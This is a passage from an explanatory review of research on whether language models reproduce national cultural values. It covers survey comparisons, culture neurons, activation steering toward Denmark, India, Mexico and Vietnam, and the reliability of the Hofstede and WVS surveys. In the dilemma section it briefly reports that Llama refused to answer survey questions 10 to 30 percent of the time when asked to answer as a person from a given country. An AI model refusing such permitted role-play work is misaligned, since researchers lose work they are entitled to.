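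In the study of 90 societies, the models' default ratings were close to their estimates for the United States, and also to those for Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Britain. When the researchers ranked the societies by how typical the models' estimates for them were, the United States came between 40th and 81st, so its resemblance to the default ratings can't be explained by its estimates being average.

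The Dutch and Japanese results show, however, that "US-centred" is a loose description. Japan fits the pattern better than its reputation suggests, since it was the most individualist of ten countries on the WVS questions that Jeripity Venkata used, which covered subjects such as divorce, religion and authority. It scored 4.07 on a five-point scale, against 3.52 for the United States and 1.94 for Nigeria.

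All three models in that study gave advice that was more individualist than the survey answers for Nigeria, by 1.85 points on average, and less individualist than those for Japan, by 0.43. Jeripity Venkata attributes the Japanese result to outdated stereotypes in the training text. But a similar pattern would appear without any stereotypes if a model gave everyone the same advice, with a score of 3.8. That advice would be 1.9 points more individualist than the survey answers for Nigeria and 0.3 points less individualist than those for Japan.

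## The search for cultural values inside the network

Most of the experiments so far judged a model by its output, whether an answer word's probability, a chosen option or a written text. A model whose output matches the surveys only weakly might still represent Danish and Vietnamese attitudes quite accurately inside the network, without the difference showing in its answers. Researchers can check this with open models, because they can read and change every number the network computes.

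Each layer of the network produces a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called the hidden state, for every word or word fragment. Attention modules pass information between words. Other modules, called MLPs, contain many small units called neurons, which respond to patterns in the hidden state and add to it. A neuron's response to a given word is called its activation. Researchers have looked for culture both in single neurons and in directions, which are patterns across the whole hidden state, such as the moral axis in XLM-R.

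### Separating culture neurons from language neurons

Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, looked for neurons that respond to a culture but not to its language. They gave four models Wikipedia text in English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian, and recorded how often each neuron's activation was above zero in each language. Dividing the six frequencies by their sum gives six shares, q, whose entropy is

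entropy = −(sum of q × ln q)

A neuron's entropy is low if it responds mainly to one language. A neuron active on 60 percent of Persian words and 2 percent of the words in each other language has an entropy of 0.64, compared with 1.79 for one equally active in all six. The 1 percent of neurons with the lowest entropy counted as language neurons.

The researchers then repeated the procedure with 69 datasets on the six cultures, including proverbs, poetry, dialects, social norms and survey questions. They removed any resulting culture neurons that were also language neurons for the same language. On average, 56.7 percent remained as "pure" culture neurons, mostly in the upper layers. No neuron was specific to all six cultures.

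The researchers tested what the neurons do by setting their activations to zero. In Llama 3.1, this made text from the matching culture harder to predict but hardly affected text from other cultures. The pure neurons accounted for about 76 percent of the effect.

This is weak evidence about values. The subtraction compares encyclopedia articles with a mixture of other genres, so a neuron that responds to Persian poetry or informal Persian could count as a pure culture neuron. The World Values Survey was part of the mixture, but the researchers turned each answer option into a separate cultural statement. "Family is important in my life" and "Family is unimportant in my life" would both count as German cultural text, so neurons selected this way can't show which statement Germans believe.

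Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, could not reproduce the result in Gemma 3 12B. About half of the culture neurons were pure, but two-thirds of those were Chinese. Only 80 of 477 German and 60 of 412 Danish neurons remained after the subtraction. Switching off the pure neurons had little effect on the model's predictions of cultural text or its answers to cultural questions. The researchers suspect that most of the supposed culture neurons are really language neurons.

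The replication also has weaknesses. Unlike the original study, it used a version of Gemma trained to follow instructions. It also asked the cultural questions in English, so a neuron that matters only for reading Persian would not affect the answer to a question about Iran.

### Neurons that contribute to the right answer

Yamamoto and colleagues developed another method, CULNIG, which scores neurons by their effect on an answer:

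score = activation × change in the right answer's probability per unit of activation

If a neuron has an activation of 2 and the probability rises by 0.03 with each unit of activation, its score is 0.06. This is roughly how much the probability would fall if the neuron were switched off. A single gradient calculation scores every neuron for a question, whereas switching them off one by one would take over a million runs for Gemma 3 12B.

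The questions were about everyday life in 16 countries, such as what preschool children in the UK commonly eat as a snack. The researchers used questions about food, work and sport to find the neurons, and questions about education, family and holidays to test them. To discount neurons that merely help with multiple-choice questions, they subtracted each neuron's score on the same answer options without the question. They also excluded the neurons that scored highest on short reading exercises whose answer was a country, to remove those that respond only to country names.

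The method selected less than 1 percent of the neurons in each of six models, mostly in the MLPs of the lower and middle layers. The table shows the scores before and after the researchers switched off these neurons.

| Model | Neurons switched off | Everyday cultural knowledge | WVS answers | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,087 | 64 → 38 | 64 → 58 | 80 → 75 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 14,273 | 61 → 40 | 64 → 61 | 81 → 79 |
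| Qwen3 14B | 7,340 | 66 → 36 | 65 → 61 | 82 → 75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,268 | 60 → 32 | 64 → 52 | 77 → 52 |
| Phi-4 | 7,447 | 64 → 35 | 65 → 66 | 80 → 71 |
| Falcon3 10B | 9,282 | 58 → 35 | 58 → 59 | 80 → 72 |
| Guessing | | 25 | 50 | 20 |

All six models lost 21 to 30 percentage points on cultural knowledge. Five of them lost at most about 4 points on two ordinary language tasks, recognising paraphrases and judging whether a sentence answers a question. Llama lost up to 16 points on these tasks and 25 on common sense, so its selected neurons were evidently not specific to culture.

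The results on values are much less clear. For the WVS questions, the researchers prompted each model to answer as a person from a particular country and measured how close its answer was to the most common one there. Before any neurons were switched off, the models scored only 8 to 15 points above guessing. Switching off the selected neurons lowered scores more than switching off random ones in three models, including Llama, and the difference was statistically significant. In Phi-4 and Falcon3, the scores rose slightly.

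The best remaining evidence that the same neurons support both facts and values comes from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3. They lost about 39 and 29 percent, respectively, of their advantage over guessing on the WVS questions, but 67 and 74 percent on everyday knowledge. Even Gemma's loss is not very stable, since its WVS score rose from 58.5 to 60.3 when the researchers switched off about twice as many neurons. A model can also beat guessing by choosing answers that are popular everywhere, so the loss may not concern differences between countries at all.

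Yamamoto and colleagues repeated the search in Gemma 3 12B with questions on whether a behaviour is acceptable in a given country. About 17 percent of the neurons they found had also been found with everyday facts. Two random sets would share about 1 percent, so knowledge of facts and knowledge of etiquette overlap in the network, though most of the neurons differ.

The search for neurons specific to one country worked better for facts than for etiquette. Switching off the neurons specific to Mexico had its largest effect on factual questions about Mexico and, on average, its second largest on those about Spain. Etiquette questions showed no such clear pattern, which the researchers take as a sign that these neurons capture less about etiquette and values.

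### One store of knowledge for several languages

The neurons selected with English questions also mattered in other languages. Yamamoto and colleagues asked for short answers in the main language of each of the 16 cultures, 13 languages in all. Switching off the selected neurons lowered accuracy from 51 to 43 percent in Gemma 3 12B and from 48 to 36 percent in Qwen3, while switching off random neurons lowered it by no more than 2 points in either model. Some of the knowledge that a model uses in Korean or Persian therefore depends on the same neurons as in English.

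This fits other research that Yamamoto and colleagues cite, in which models convert different languages into a shared representation in the early layers, process it in the middle layers and convert the result back into a specific language in the upper layers. If so, Namazifard and Galke's neurons lie mainly where the network prepares output in a particular language, which is another reason to suspect that they respond to language.

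The researchers conclude that the selected neurons store pieces of knowledge. None of them seems to act as a switch that makes a model answer as an Iranian or a Korean would. The highest-scoring general culture neuron in Gemma 3 12B contributed to the right answer on only 29 percent of the questions the model answered confidently, and the highest-scoring Iranian neuron did so on 38 percent of those about Iran.

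A model can have knowledge of a country's values without holding those values. For example, it can predict how Egyptians answer a question about God but never express their views by default. The WVS test named a country in every prompt, so it measured this kind of knowledge.

*The Culture Within* shows that such knowledge may do little to constrain an answer. It tested three models on local customs, such as whether an Indonesian host should open a present immediately, and then added a false statement about the custom. On questions that the models had answered correctly from the country's name alone, accuracy fell to 26 percent for Llama 3.1, 18 percent for Gemma 3 and 53 percent for Qwen 3.5 after the false statement was added. When the researchers stopped the answer from drawing on the statement inside the network, accuracy rose to 89 percent for Llama and 86 percent for Gemma.

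The models still had the knowledge but had followed the prompt instead. Deferring to a user who seems to know the place may be reasonable, but it makes these customs look more like stored information than convictions. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026), which also tests facts, makes a related distinction in 18 open models between knowledge of mythology that researchers can find in the activations and knowledge that reaches the output.

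### Survey questions rewritten as dilemmas

Studying values more directly requires questions that force a choice. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, used the ten WVS questions behind Inglehart and Welzel's map. Asking models these questions outright had worked badly. Llama refused to answer 10 percent of the time when told to play a person from a country, and 30 percent when given a detailed profile of the person. Around 40 percent of Qwen's answers were near the middle of the scale.

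The researchers therefore had Gemini 2.5 Flash turn the questions into dilemmas about family, work and the law. For example, a question about the importance of religion became a dilemma in which an employer plans to replace religious holidays with elective ones, and the model must support or oppose the plan. The researchers selected 600 of the generated dilemmas, using half to develop the method and half to test it.

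Each model chose between options A and B. The score P is the probability of the letter for the secular or self-expressive option, divided by the combined probability of both letters. Choenni and colleagues calculated their score the same way, but here the answer words are always "A" and "B", in random order, so the score doesn't depend on how common the word for "important" is in some language. However, the dilemmas were all in English, so the study doesn't show whether that improvement would change the results across languages.

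To test whether the dilemmas and the survey questions measure the same thing, the researchers gave both to 65 Vietnamese people. Each person answered the ten questions and three matching dilemmas per question. The table gives the Spearman correlation between people's survey answers and their dilemma choices, where a positive number means the two agree.

| Traditional to secular-rational | Correlation | Survival to self-expression | Correlation |
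|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of God | 0.65 | Homosexuality | 0.57 |
| Respect for authority | 0.58 | Happiness | 0.20 |
| Independence or obedience in children | 0.41 | Signing petitions | 0.13 |
| National pride | 0.12 | Security or self-expression | −0.11 |
| Abortion | 0.07 | Trust in people | −0.30 |

Dang and colleagues count six of the ten topics as confirmed, but two of the six are doubtful. Trust is significant in the wrong direction, meaning that people who said they trusted others tended to choose the less trusting option. Abortion is significant only in a separate regression. Of the other four (God, authority, independence and homosexuality), only homosexuality supports the axis from survival to self-expression. Movement along that axis in the experiments may have little to do with the happiness or trust that the survey records.

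### Steering models towards four countries

Dang and colleagues then tried to move the models on the map by changing their hidden states, a technique called activation steering. They ran each development dilemma through a model twice, once with each option attached, and subtracted the hidden state for the traditional option from that for the secular one. The average of these differences is the steering vector, and the same method gave a vector for the other axis. During a test, they added a multiple of it to the hidden state:

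new state = old state + strength × steering vector

Suppose a state had only two numbers, which averaged (0.9, 0.2) with the secular option and (0.5, 0.4) with the traditional one. The vector is the difference between these averages, (0.4, −0.2). Adding it at a strength of 0.35 raises the first number by 0.14 and lowers the second by 0.07. The researchers added the vector in four layers of each model, chosen because changes there affected the answers most.

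The researchers tested versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma with 3 to 4 billion parameters, using Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam as targets. For each country, they chose the steering strength that brought the model closest to that country's position on the development dilemmas. The table shows the distance from the country's position on the map for the unaltered model and for the model with both a steering vector and a detailed profile of a person from the country.

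| Target | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 2.14 → 1.63 | 1.71 → 1.30 | 2.08 → 0.48 |
| India | 3.66 → 0.75 | 2.45 → 1.86 | 3.59 → 0.63 |
| Mexico | 3.90 → 1.60 | 2.65 → 2.05 | 3.81 → 0.59 |
| Vietnam | 3.05 → 1.67 | 1.80 → 1.14 | 2.97 → 0.30 |

All 12 distances shrank, and all but Gemma's for Denmark shrank significantly. Qwen came very close to all four countries. But each country's profile contained its average answers to the ten WVS questions. The prompt for India, for example, described God as very important and abortion as rarely justifiable. Since the researchers supplied the target values in words and then tuned the strength to the target position, a small final distance is little evidence of what the model had learned about India.

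In most cases, the profile and steering vector together brought the model closer to the target country than the profile alone. With only the profile, Qwen's distance was 2.40 from India and 3.48 from Mexico, far above the figures in the table. For Gemma, however, the profile alone came closer to Denmark (1.19) and Vietnam (1.18) than the combination did.

The profiles also seem to contain an error. All four describe the person as "not very happy" or "not at all happy", although Danes and Mexicans usually report high happiness in surveys. A reversed answer scale would explain this.

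Another problem is the conversion of probabilities into map positions. The researchers stretched P to the range of each survey question, so a model with a P of 0.95 gets 1 + 0.95 × 9 = 9.55 on a scale from 1 to 10. A population's average is seldom that close to either end, because some people disagree. A model that always chooses decisively may therefore land far from every country, and steering could bring it closer just by making it less decisive. This can't explain the whole effect, since steering with a negative strength moved the models in the opposite direction, but steering with a random vector of the same length would show how much of the effect it explains.

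Steering with both the vector and the profile also lowered accuracy on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, from 61 to 54 percent in Gemma and from 73 to 70 percent in Qwen.

### When one axis moves, so does the other

A vector that changed only religious values should leave self-expression alone. Dang and colleagues measured how far this was from being true:

coupling = shift on the other axis / shift on the intended axis

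The ratio is 0 if the other axis does not move and 1 if both move equally far. With the steering vector alone, it was 0.72 for Llama, 0.77 for Gemma and 0.81 for Qwen. Adding the country profile reduced it to 0.53 for Llama but lowered it only slightly for the other two.

The researchers point out that the axes are also related in human data, with a correlation of 0.474 across countries. Secular societies tend to value self-expression more, and text from and about them presumably reflects this. The two figures measure different things, but if both axes have the same spread, a correlation of 0.474 means that a country one unit higher on one axis is on average about 0.47 units higher on the other. The axes would then be more tightly linked in the models than they are across countries.

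The tighter coupling could come from the dilemmas. Gemini wrote them for both axes, and the secular and self-expressive options may share a permissive or modern tone. A vector that captures this tone would move both axes even if the model represented religion and self-expression separately. Answers from people in several countries to the same dilemmas would help distinguish the explanations, but all 65 respondents came from one country.

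The effect also depended on the subject of the dilemma. In Qwen, the vector for self-expression moved answers towards self-expression in work dilemmas and away from it in legal ones, leaving almost no overall change. This makes it hard to interpret the vector as representing a single value.

### Steering a direction and using it

Adding a vector to a model's activations shows that later layers respond to that direction, but not that the activations shift that way on their own when the question changes from Danish to Vietnamese. Even if a model responds strongly to the added vector, its language differences could still come from word associations or translation errors.

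A pattern can also predict an answer without controlling it. In *The Culture Within*, a single feature of Qwen's hidden state predicted whether the model would reject a false statement about a custom. Given one answer that rejected such a statement and one that did not, the feature ranked them correctly 83 to 87 percent of the time. But switching the feature off left the rejection rate at 46 percent, and switching it on raised the rate by only about 3 percentage points.

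Researchers could test the steering vectors directly by giving the model the same dilemmas in Danish and Vietnamese. They could measure where the two sets of hidden states lie along a vector, remove the difference, and check whether the answers still differ. If the answers became alike, that direction would be part of the reason the model answers differently in the two languages. No published study appears to have done this for the WVS axes.

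### Distances between countries in the hidden states

The closest comparison with survey data kept the language fixed and varied the country named in the question. *The Culture Within* recorded the hidden states of three models just before they answered English questions about customs in 75 countries. For each country, the researchers averaged the states over all its questions and subtracted the average for all countries. They then measured the distance between each pair of countries in these results, in the answers to 33 WVS questions, and in the positions on the two map axes. The survey covered 43 of the countries, which form 903 pairs.

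| Spearman correlation with WVS distances | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer chosen in advance | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Same layer, after removing geography | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| Layer with the highest correlation | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |

Countries with similar survey answers tend to have similar representations. Geographic distance alone correlates at 0.25 with the survey, but the match remains after the researchers control for distance and world region. The match is also unlikely to be chance, because shuffling the countries 2,000 times never produced one as strong. The figures for Qwen are clearly higher than the 0.12 that Choenni and colleagues found for mT5's answers in different languages before further training, although their comparison covered 13 languages and used a much smaller model.

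Part of the match may come from the questions. The researchers wrote a separate set for each country, based on a guide to its customs. If two countries' guides both cover respect for elders, their questions will be similar and so will the hidden states, even if the countries' names have no effect. The paper also measures how the hidden state changes when the prompt adds the country's name, which avoids this problem, but it uses that measure for other analyses. Repeating the WVS comparison with it would give a cleaner result.

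A match could also reflect facts about countries that correlate with their values, such as the majority religion and official language that Egypt and Morocco share. Controlling for religion, language and national income as well as geography would make the test stricter.

No published study seems to have compared survey distances with hidden states in different prompt languages. The nearest evidence comes from the political texts that Amayuelas and colleagues analysed. Across 330 groupings of the languages by the models' leanings, the median agreement with a division of the world into civilisations was 0.03, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

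Comparing survey distances with a model's hidden states in different languages would need the same controls as comparing them with its outputs. These are a control for how closely the languages are related and a control using sentences unrelated to values. The results would point to values only if the match with survey distances were better for value questions than for the unrelated sentences.

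## How far surveys and web text each represent a population

Even a model that reproduced a country's values perfectly could match a survey only as well as the survey measures those values, yet experiments with language models usually treat the survey result as the right answer. The text a model learns from may also represent a population poorly, because it comes only from people who write and covers only what they choose to write about.

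### Questions that don't move together

Each Hofstede dimension combines four VSM questions. If all four measure individualism, countries that score high on one should tend to score high on the others. Cronbach's alpha expresses how far this is true. For k questions with an average correlation of r between them, its standardised form is

α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

A common minimum for alpha is 0.70, which a four-question scale reaches when the average correlation between its questions is 0.37. Gerlach and Eriksson calculated alpha from their averages for 57 countries. The table compares their results with those of Hofstede's 1980 scales, and the last column shows the average correlation between questions, calculated from alpha with the formula.

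| Scale | Questions | Alpha | Average correlation between questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance, 1980 | 3 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Individualism, 1980 | 6 | 0.77 | 0.36 |
| Power distance, VSM 2013 | 4 | −0.71 | −0.12 |
| Individualism, VSM 2013 | 4 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Indulgence, VSM 2013 | 4 | 0.31 | 0.10 |

Answers to the four individualism questions are almost uncorrelated, and answers to the power distance questions are slightly negatively correlated. Hofstede had suggested that poorly matched samples contributed to an earlier failure of this kind. Gerlach and Eriksson therefore repeated the calculation with a much more uniform group, 8,620 female students aged 18 to 28, but no alpha exceeded 0.37.

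The question about time for home life, which counts towards individualism, correlated at −0.20 with the published individualism scores. The correlation should be positive, but with 51 countries, −0.20 is too small to distinguish from zero. The question about having two bosses had the highest correlation of the 12, at 0.54 with the published power distance scores. It is the only one of the four power distance questions that resembles a question from the original IBM survey.

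A score can be valid even if its items have low internal consistency. For example, a count of household possessions can measure wealth even if owning a bicycle doesn't predict owning a refrigerator. But outside evidence has to support such a score, and the new VSM scores correlated at no more than 0.28 with the published ones.

Beugelsdijk and Welzel (2018), in *Dimensions and Dynamics of National Culture*, explain that the published country scores for two of Hofstede's dimensions, long-term orientation and indulgence, use data from the World Values Survey instead of Hofstede's questionnaire. On these dimensions, the models in the 2022 study therefore answered different questions from the populations they were compared with. This overlap also means that the study's two surveys are not fully independent, so failures to match both are somewhat weaker evidence than two independent failures would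 be.

The published scores also change. According to The Culture Factor's *Frequently asked questions*, the company, formerly called Hofstede Insights, replaced its scores for individualism and long-term orientation in October 2023. The United States' individualism score fell sharply. The company suggests that rising inequality may be one reason, and that the mostly white IBM sample may have made the original score too high. Models tested before and after the change may have been compared with different scores for the same dimension.

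### Two dimensions that may exist only inside IBM

Brendan McSweeney published the best-known criticism of Hofstede's work in 2002, calling it a triumph of faith. He doubted that questionnaires filled in decades earlier by one company's staff could describe national cultures. Hofstede replied in *Dimensions do not exist* (2002) that he had measured differences between countries, which any well-matched samples can show. In the early 1970s he had asked some of the same questions of 362 managers from about 30 countries who worked for other organisations, and he found the major differences between countries again. By 2001 he had counted more than 400 significant correlations between his scores and outside data such as national income.

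That is a serious answer to the charge of faith, though a count of successes is hard to judge without knowing the number of failures. Hofstede also conceded that, although replications usually confirm most of the dimensions, "different replications confirm different dimensions."

Later work identified which of Hofstede's dimensions fail. *A revision of Hofstede's model of national culture* (Minkov, 2017) used a new survey of nearly 53,000 people in 56 countries. Minkov had worked with Hofstede for years and co-wrote the manual for the VSM 2013. An improved version of individualism held up well, and power distance looked like part of it. Uncertainty avoidance and masculinity were not internally consistent, and neither predicted what it should. For example, masculinity was unrelated to how much a country values achievement and competition.

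In *A test of Hofstede's model of culture following his own approach*, Minkov and Kaasa (2020) used questions on work goals and stress at work from nationally representative samples in 47 countries. This addressed a possible objection that Hofstede had asked about work, while the newer surveys asked about life in general. The same two dimensions failed again, and the researchers call them artefacts of the IBM data.

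This casts doubt on the highest correlation in the 2022 study, mBERT's 0.73 on masculinity. If Minkov and Kaasa are right, either the model matched a pattern among IBM's staff around 1970 that the general population didn't share or, more likely, the correlation arose by chance.

Individualism would be a fairer test, but the 13 countries are badly suited to it. In the older published scores, 12 of them lie between 14 and 41, and only Germany is higher, at 67. The study left out English, Dutch and the Scandinavian languages, so most countries at the individualist end are missing.

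### The highest score a model could reach

Two human surveys of the same thing also disagree to some extent. Across 46 countries, Gerlach and Eriksson found a correlation of 0.65 between their samples, mostly students, and the nationally representative WVS on how much people value autonomy. They report that repeated measurements with early versions of the VSM correlated at 0.61 to 0.75.

If one treats these figures as the survey's reliability, the attenuation formula used earlier for noisy model answers gives the highest correlation with the survey that a flawless, noise-free model could be expected to reach. This maximum is the square root of the reliability, which is 0.78 for a reliability of 0.61 and 0.87 for 0.75.

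A narrow choice of countries lowers the ceiling further. Suppose two good measurements correlate at 0.7 over a full list of countries, and a study picks countries with only 60 percent of the usual spread. The expected correlation among them is

0.6 × 0.7 / √(1 − 0.7² + 0.6² × 0.7²) ≈ 0.51

because the noise stays the same while the real differences shrink.

These reliabilities explain little of the weak correlation with the WVS in the 2022 study. Correcting for even the lowest of them would raise mBERT's average correlation across the categories only from 0.15 to 0.19.

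For Hofstede's scores, by contrast, even a model that perfectly imitated Gerlach and Eriksson's respondents would match the published values only weakly. With 13 countries, the correlation would be statistically significant only about 8% to 14% of the time.

### Whether WVS answers mean the same everywhere

The WVS avoids many of these difficulties, but combining its questions creates another problem. Researchers who average answers on abortion, homosexuality and national pride assume that the answers measure the same underlying attitude in Pakistan as in Germany. Methodologists call this assumption measurement invariance and test it by checking whether the questions relate to one another in the same way within each country.

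Alemán and Woods (2016), in *Value Orientations From the World Values Survey*, found little evidence that the two axes of Inglehart and Welzel's map correspond to consistent attitudes among individuals. Welzel's revised pair of axes did somewhat better, but neither pair was very comparable between countries, except among a few advanced post-industrial democracies. Of the 13 countries in the 2022 study, Germany would clearly belong to that group and most of the others would not. *The Index of Emancipative Values* (2018) reached a similar conclusion about one of Welzel's revised axes.

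*Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2016), a defense published in the same journal issue as Alemán and Woods's article, argues that this is the wrong test because questions can be unrelated among individuals and still form a meaningful pattern among country averages. On this view, a measure is good if it predicts other things about countries.

Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023), in *Non-invariance*, added an argument from arithmetic. Their point is that answer scales have ends, and countries whose averages lie near an end will show weaker links between questions whatever the respondents mean. A simplified case with yes-or-no answers shows how. Suppose that everyone who accepts abortion also accepts homosexuality, in both of two countries. If p is the share who accept abortion and q the larger share who accept homosexuality, the correlation between the answers is

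√(p × (1 − q) / (q × (1 − p)))

| Country | Accept abortion | Accept homosexuality | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 58% | 0.85 |
| B | 2% | 10% | 0.43 |

The two countries have the same eight-point gap and the same logic connecting the two opinions, but an invariance test could still indicate that the questions work differently in each country.

Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, replied that statistical methods for ordered answer options can deal with this problem. They also argued that the alternative, validating an index by its correlations with other measures, is circular. If an index means different things in Sweden and Pakistan, correlating it with democracy, for example, already compares unlike things, so the correlation can't show that the index is valid. *Against the Mainstream*, a further reply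 from the other side, gives a mathematical proof that differences between averages produce the test failures.

Both sides have a point, and the consequences for language models depend on what is being compared. Dang and colleagues' steering experiments aimed at positions on the map, so the whole dispute applies to them. Arora and colleagues rescaled the answers to each question to a 0–1 scale and averaged them within each category, which relies on a weaker form of the disputed assumption. Comparing one question at a time requires only that people understand that question in the same way. The study of 90 societies did roughly this with its 150 ratings and still found low correlations, so doubtful indices can't be the general explanation for weak matches.

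### Who writes the text

The WVS tries to give every adult in a country a chance of being interviewed, including, for example, a Pakistani farmer who can't read and so contributes nothing to Urdu Wikipedia. Nobody samples the people who write training text. Nine in ten of the editors who answered a Wikimedia Foundation survey in 2011 were men, and well under half of the people in Pakistan and Bangladesh were online when Facebook collected the text for XLM-R.

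Some of the text has no local author. Bots created a large share of the articles in the Vietnamese Wikipedia, many of them short entries on plant and animal species. This helps explain why it has twice as many articles as the Korean edition. On the wider web, Thompson and colleagues (2024) found that machine translations make up a large part of the text in languages with a small online presence. A Tagalog page translated from English expresses the views of its English-speaking author.

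Arora and colleagues cited a study by Hara, Shachaf and Hew (2010) as a reason to expect Hofstede's differences in Wikipedia. The study compared how editors of the English, Hebrew, Japanese and Malay editions behave towards one another, and used Hofstede's dimensions to interpret the differences. But it examined discussion pages, where editors argue with, thank and correct each other, whereas mBERT and XLM were trained on articles. Wikipedia's rules require articles to describe opinions neutrally, so other editors would delete an editor's own view of divorce. Four languages are also too few to test a correlation.

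Researchers could check how much it matters who writes the text by giving World Values Survey questions to the active editors of each Wikipedia edition. If Korean editors differ from Turkish editors in the same way that Koreans in general differ from Turks, the editors' unusual age, sex and education would matter little for comparing how the populations rank. Hofstede relied on the same reasoning when he compared IBM staff across countries. But this reasoning requires samples with similar kinds of people in each country, and editors of a large, old edition may well differ from editors of a small one.

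### Opinions in text and associations in text

Even text from a representative group of authors may not reveal what they think. Joseph and colleagues (2021) avoided the problem of representativeness by comparing each person's survey answers with their own tweets. The study covered 1,129 Americans who had shared their Twitter accounts, and human readers inferred their positions on four subjects from the tweets. The readers seldom missed people who were for or against something, but in several cases, many of the people they labelled as for or against had given a different answer in the survey.

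The researchers attribute the mismatch to opinions that changed between the tweet and the survey, errors by both respondents and readers, and differences in what the two methods measure. For example, someone can mock a politician's speech and still vote for that politician. The task is harder for a language model than for these readers because it is given no names and isn't told whose opinion to infer.

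Lewis and Lupyan (2020), however, found that text and speakers matched on one gender stereotype across 25 languages. In languages whose text linked men with careers and women with family more strongly, speakers tended to make the same link more strongly. To measure the link in text, they used word vectors, which are lists of numbers computed from the words that appear near each word, and compared the vectors for male and female words with those for words such as "salary" and "home". To measure it in speakers, they used results from over 650,000 people who had taken an implicit association test, which measures how fast people sort words when "man" and "career" share a key and when "woman" and "career" do.

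Text can preserve a psychological difference between language communities, and a model can learn it. Why does this work for gender but so poorly for religion and thrift?

One reason is that the test and the word vectors both measure how strongly things are associated, the test for ideas in a person's mind and the vectors for words in text. Surveys measure approval, which has no such direct counterpart in text. For example, a newspaper that condemns divorce and one that defends it both put "divorce" near "marriage", "court" and "children".

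Writers also reveal the association without meaning to. Every sentence that mentions a mother who cooks or a manager and his secretary adds a little evidence, whatever its subject, and editors don't remove it for lack of neutrality. Opinions about whether parents should teach children thrift are rare in comparison. The method also averages over many words, so one rare or oddly translated word has little effect on the result, whereas the 2022 probes relied on one pair of answer words at a time.

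People who take an association test on a website may also resemble the people who write web text more than a WVS sample does, because they are volunteers with internet access.

Grammar accounts for some of the pattern, since languages that mark gender in the names of occupations, as English does with "waiter" and "waitress", tended to show stronger associations. Many of the 25 languages are also related, so they amount to fewer than 25 independent cases. Still, the result is good evidence that web text reflects some differences between populations. A preference between "important" and "unimportant" may not be a good way to detect them.

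### One language, one country, one culture

The 2022 study uses Malay to represent Malaysia, and Malaysia to represent a culture. Languages and countries don't match one to one, since a country can have several languages and a language can cross borders. Arora and colleagues say they disregard speakers elsewhere, including diaspora communities. An article in Turkish may come from Berlin, and one in Persian may come from Los Angeles, written by someone who left Iran over a disagreement about religion.

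A country can also have several languages. The WVS sample for Malaysia includes people who speak Chinese or Tamil at home, and the one for the Philippines includes many whose first language is Cebuano. Their answers count toward the national average, but they are unlikely to have written the Malay or Tagalog web text. The survey already records the language of the interview, so comparing a model's answers to Tagalog prompts with those of people interviewed in Tagalog would remove one mismatch.

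The second step, from country to culture, has been disputed for decades. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture*, combined 558 studies that had used Hofstede's framework. About 80 percent of the variation in values was within countries and 20 percent was between them. They suggest it may make more sense to speak of the cultures of professions or social classes. They also point out that many borders never followed cultural lines, such as those of Nigeria, which Britain formed from two colonies in 1914. Hofstede himself found an even smaller country effect, which explained 4.2 percent of the variation in individual answers.

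Small shares like these don't make national averages worthless. If s is the share of variation between countries, the reliability of an average over n people is

n × s / (1 + (n − 1) × s)

| People per country | Country explains 4.2% | Country explains 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.47 | 0.83 |
| 50 | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| 400 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

With 400 people, individual differences nearly cancel out. This is also why Hofstede's manual recommends at least 50 respondents per country. His own scores for the Arab world came from only 141 people in seven countries, about 20 each, so he merged the countries into one region.

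The table also helps explain the ceiling. Gerlach and Eriksson surveyed about 400 people per country, and the WVS usually surveys more, so the two sets of results could correlate above 0.9 if sampling error were the only difference between them. The actual correlation was 0.65. The rest of the gap must come from who the respondents were, when they answered and how the questions were asked, so interviewing more people would not close it.

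There is also evidence that countries are meaningful units for comparing values. Minkov and Hofstede (2012), in *Is National Culture a Meaningful Concept?*, found that regions cluster by country in their values. This is consistent with 80 percent of the variation lying within countries. Suppose 20 percent of the variation lies between countries, 3 percent between regions of the same country and 77 percent between people in the same region. Regional averages will then group by country, even though people in the same region differ widely.

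Averaging across individuals is less dependable for a language model. A model trained on text from thousands of equally active Korean writers would learn something like a national average. But if a few dozen people write most of a small Wikipedia edition, their personal views may outweigh anything typical of the country, as could also happen in Hofstede's samples of 20 Egyptians or Kuwaitis.

Bilingual people offer another comparison, perhaps the most suitable one. Harzing (2005) gave students in 24 countries a questionnaire either in English or in their own language. The countries differed less when students answered in English, so the language of a questionnaire does affect the answers. Yet Hofstede's 362 managers all answered in English and still showed the major national differences, so people evidently keep most of their values when they change language.

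A multilingual model has no nationality, so whatever its output reflects about Turkey when the prompt doesn't name the country must come from the Turkish words. The 2022 study compared this effect of language with the entire difference between two populations. In bilingual people, switching languages produces only part of that difference.
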